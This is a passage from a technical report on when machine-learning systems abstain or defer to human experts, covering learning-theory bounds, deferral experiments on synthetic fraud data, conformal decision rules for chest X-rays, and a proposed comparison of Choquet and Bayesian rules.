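A strict threshold takes more data to learn even without distribution shift. Jiang studies how far a learner's score falls short of perfect under the scoring scheme from the first section that deducts t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. Relative to a perfect score, an abstention loses 1 point and a mistake loses K = 1/(1 − t). K is 5 at the ward's threshold of 0.8 and 10 at 0.9.

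For a learner that never abstains, the worst-case shortfall after n examples is roughly proportional to K/n, so moving from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the data needed for the same shortfall. Jiang proves that the option to abstain doesn't reduce this cost at all for thresholds up to 1/2. Above 1/2, abstaining lowers the shortfall by a factor of at most K/2, which is 2.5 at a threshold of 0.8. The size of the gain depends on the kind of rule the system has to learn:

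| Rule to learn | Gain from abstaining | Data needed for the same shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above an unknown cut-off | Proportional to K | Hardly grows with K |
| An unknown subset of many features, all present | Proportional to log K | Grows like K/log K |
| One reading within an unknown interval, or a weighted sum of several readings above a cut-off | A constant factor | Grows like K |

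These are orders of magnitude, and the last two rows apply once there is plenty of data. The first and last rows differ because of where the learner is uncertain. If illness means a temperature above some cut-off, the learner can abstain between the highest healthy reading and the lowest ill one, and answer everywhere else. If illness means a reading within some narrow interval and no example has fallen in it yet, the interval could be almost anywhere, so the learner would have to abstain on nearly every patient to be safe.

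A model that combines many measurements from an X-ray is probably closer to the last row, so the ward should not expect abstention to make up for a lack of data. The theorem assumes error-free labels and examples from the same population as the new cases, so it doesn't give the amount of data needed under a shift.

### Deferral when the data change

Learned deferral trains a system to estimate whether the model or a particular person is more likely to be right. Distribution shift can make the estimates of both the model's and the person's accuracy unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, therefore argues for switching to another deferral policy when uncertainty rises.

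An earlier thesis of the same title by Pearson (2024) describes two such systems and gives detailed results. The first estimates how common cases like the new one were in the training data, separately for fraudulent and legitimate applications. If the case looks unusual for both, the system sends it to the person with the best average record. Otherwise, it uses learned deferral. As cases become less familiar, the second system gradually lowers the model's confidence and moves its estimate of each person's accuracy towards that person's average.

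The test used synthetic applications for bank accounts that a first model had flagged as suspicious. Pearson altered 20% of the test cases by adding noise, and let each system send 40% of all cases to five simulated experts. A missed fraud cost 1 and a false alarm 0.056. The table gives the cost per 100 cases, with the experts' errors included:

| Deferral policy | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
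|---|---|---|---|
| Switch for unfamiliar cases | 5.18 | 5.25 | 4.83 |
| Gradual adjustment | 5.17 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| Learned deferral alone | 5.55 | 5.84 | 5.89 |
| Unfamiliar cases to a random expert | 5.39 | 5.71 | 5.75 |
| Random cases to experts | 5.70 | 6.04 | 6.08 |

The switching policy did best under high noise, where it detected nearly all of the altered cases. A milder shift can be harder to handle because the system detects less of it. In a wider set of experiments, learned deferral beat the policy of sending unfamiliar cases to experts about 94% of the time when noise was mild and at least 40% of cases were deferred. It lost about 78% of the time under medium and high noise.

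The experiment used a formula to generate the experts' errors, so it can't show how real investigators would handle unfamiliar applications. Random noise is also easier to recognize than a new kind of fraud that resembles ordinary business. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) made a similar comparison on eye-care data, both in and out of distribution, and concluded that uncertainty scores may be a promising basis for deferral.

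In this report's terms, the switch amounts to setting δ near 1 for unfamiliar cases and near 0 for the rest. But it always defers to the person on unfamiliar cases, whereas a Choquet rule would also take into account how well the person's accuracy on those cases is known.

### Conformal sets and the worst label

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, connect conformal prediction to cautious decisions. Their rule picks the action with the best worst-case payoff over the labels in a prediction set, which contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 98%. They tested it on chest X-rays with these payoffs:

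| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains only pneumonia, the rule selects antibiotics. If it contains both "normal" and pneumonia, the worst payoffs are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the rule selects more tests, which counts as abstaining here.

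This is also a Choquet rule, with a capacity that gives a weight of 1 to every event containing the whole prediction set and 0 to every other event. The integral is then the lowest payoff within the set. Labels outside the set don't affect the decision, however bad their consequences, so the rule can ignore a rare but fatal condition.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the rule suits someone who wants to maximize value at risk, the payoff they will get or exceed with a chosen probability. They also show how to build the sets to maximize this guaranteed payoff on average. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) points out that any set with the promised coverage gives a valid guarantee, while a well-chosen one gives a higher payoff.

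In the X-ray experiment, a rule that maximized expected payoff chose no action for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. The new method lowered this to under 10% at a miss rate of 2%, and average payoff fell by less than 5%.

The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, but only on average over patients. If 10% of patients have COVID-19, a 2% overall miss rate could mean missing the true label for 20% of those with the disease. The guarantee also requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable. The experiments on patients and film recommendations each split a single dataset into parts, so neither tested the method under distribution shift.

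Some conformal methods are meant to correct for shift by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested one such method on seven datasets. Under severe shift, its intervals for the points it answered contained the true value at about the target rate, with one exception, but it abstained on 85% of all points. The intervals from an ensemble of networks contained the true value only 60% of the time. Small calibration sets also made the weighted method abstain when there was no shift, on 31% of points in one dataset.

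### A test that would isolate the capacity

None of these experiments shows whether a capacity is better than a probability. The learned error score in *SHIFT-JEV* broke the limit less often than the top probability, but it is itself an ordinary probability estimate that uses more information. A fair test would therefore give the same model, training data and measure of unfamiliarity to three rules:

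1. A plain threshold on the model's confidence.
2. A Bayesian rule that turns all the evidence, including unfamiliarity, into one probability.
3. A Choquet rule that turns the same evidence into a capacity.

A useful fourth rule would be the Bayesian rule with a fixed bonus for abstaining, since such a bonus can be equivalent to guarding against the worst shift.

Designers would tune all the rules on familiar data and a few known shifts, then test them on kinds of shift not used in tuning. They would first adjust each rule's cut-off until every rule answered the same share of the shifted cases, then compare selective risks to measure how well the rules rank cases. They would also test the rules with their original cut-offs and report coverage, violations and average payoff, counting the errors of the people who take over. This second test measures whether a rule becomes more cautious by the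 right amount without being retuned.

The test also needs decisions that could change when a capacity replaces a probability. The earlier choice between two opposite answers, with equal stakes for right and wrong, would work because only the Choquet rule can strictly prefer to abstain. A single right-or-wrong answer with fixed payoffs would be unsuitable, since a Bayesian can copy the Choquet rule there. We could then count how many answers are right in the cases where only the Bayesian answers. If more than half are right, the Choquet rule's caution was a mistake. Decisions with three or more possible payoffs, and doctors with short track records, would provide more cases where the rules can disagree.

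Distinguishing a risk of 5% from one of 8% takes roughly 1,000 answers per rule if the rules are tested on different cases, and fewer if they are tested on the same ones. Each environment in *SHIFT-JEV* had only 153 to 500 questions.

A search of papers since June 2025 found none that tests a capacity or Choquet rule in this comparison. Löhr and colleagues ran a partly similar experiment, applying the same tail-loss rule to credal sets and to best-fitting probabilities, but their systems could not abstain at a known payoff.
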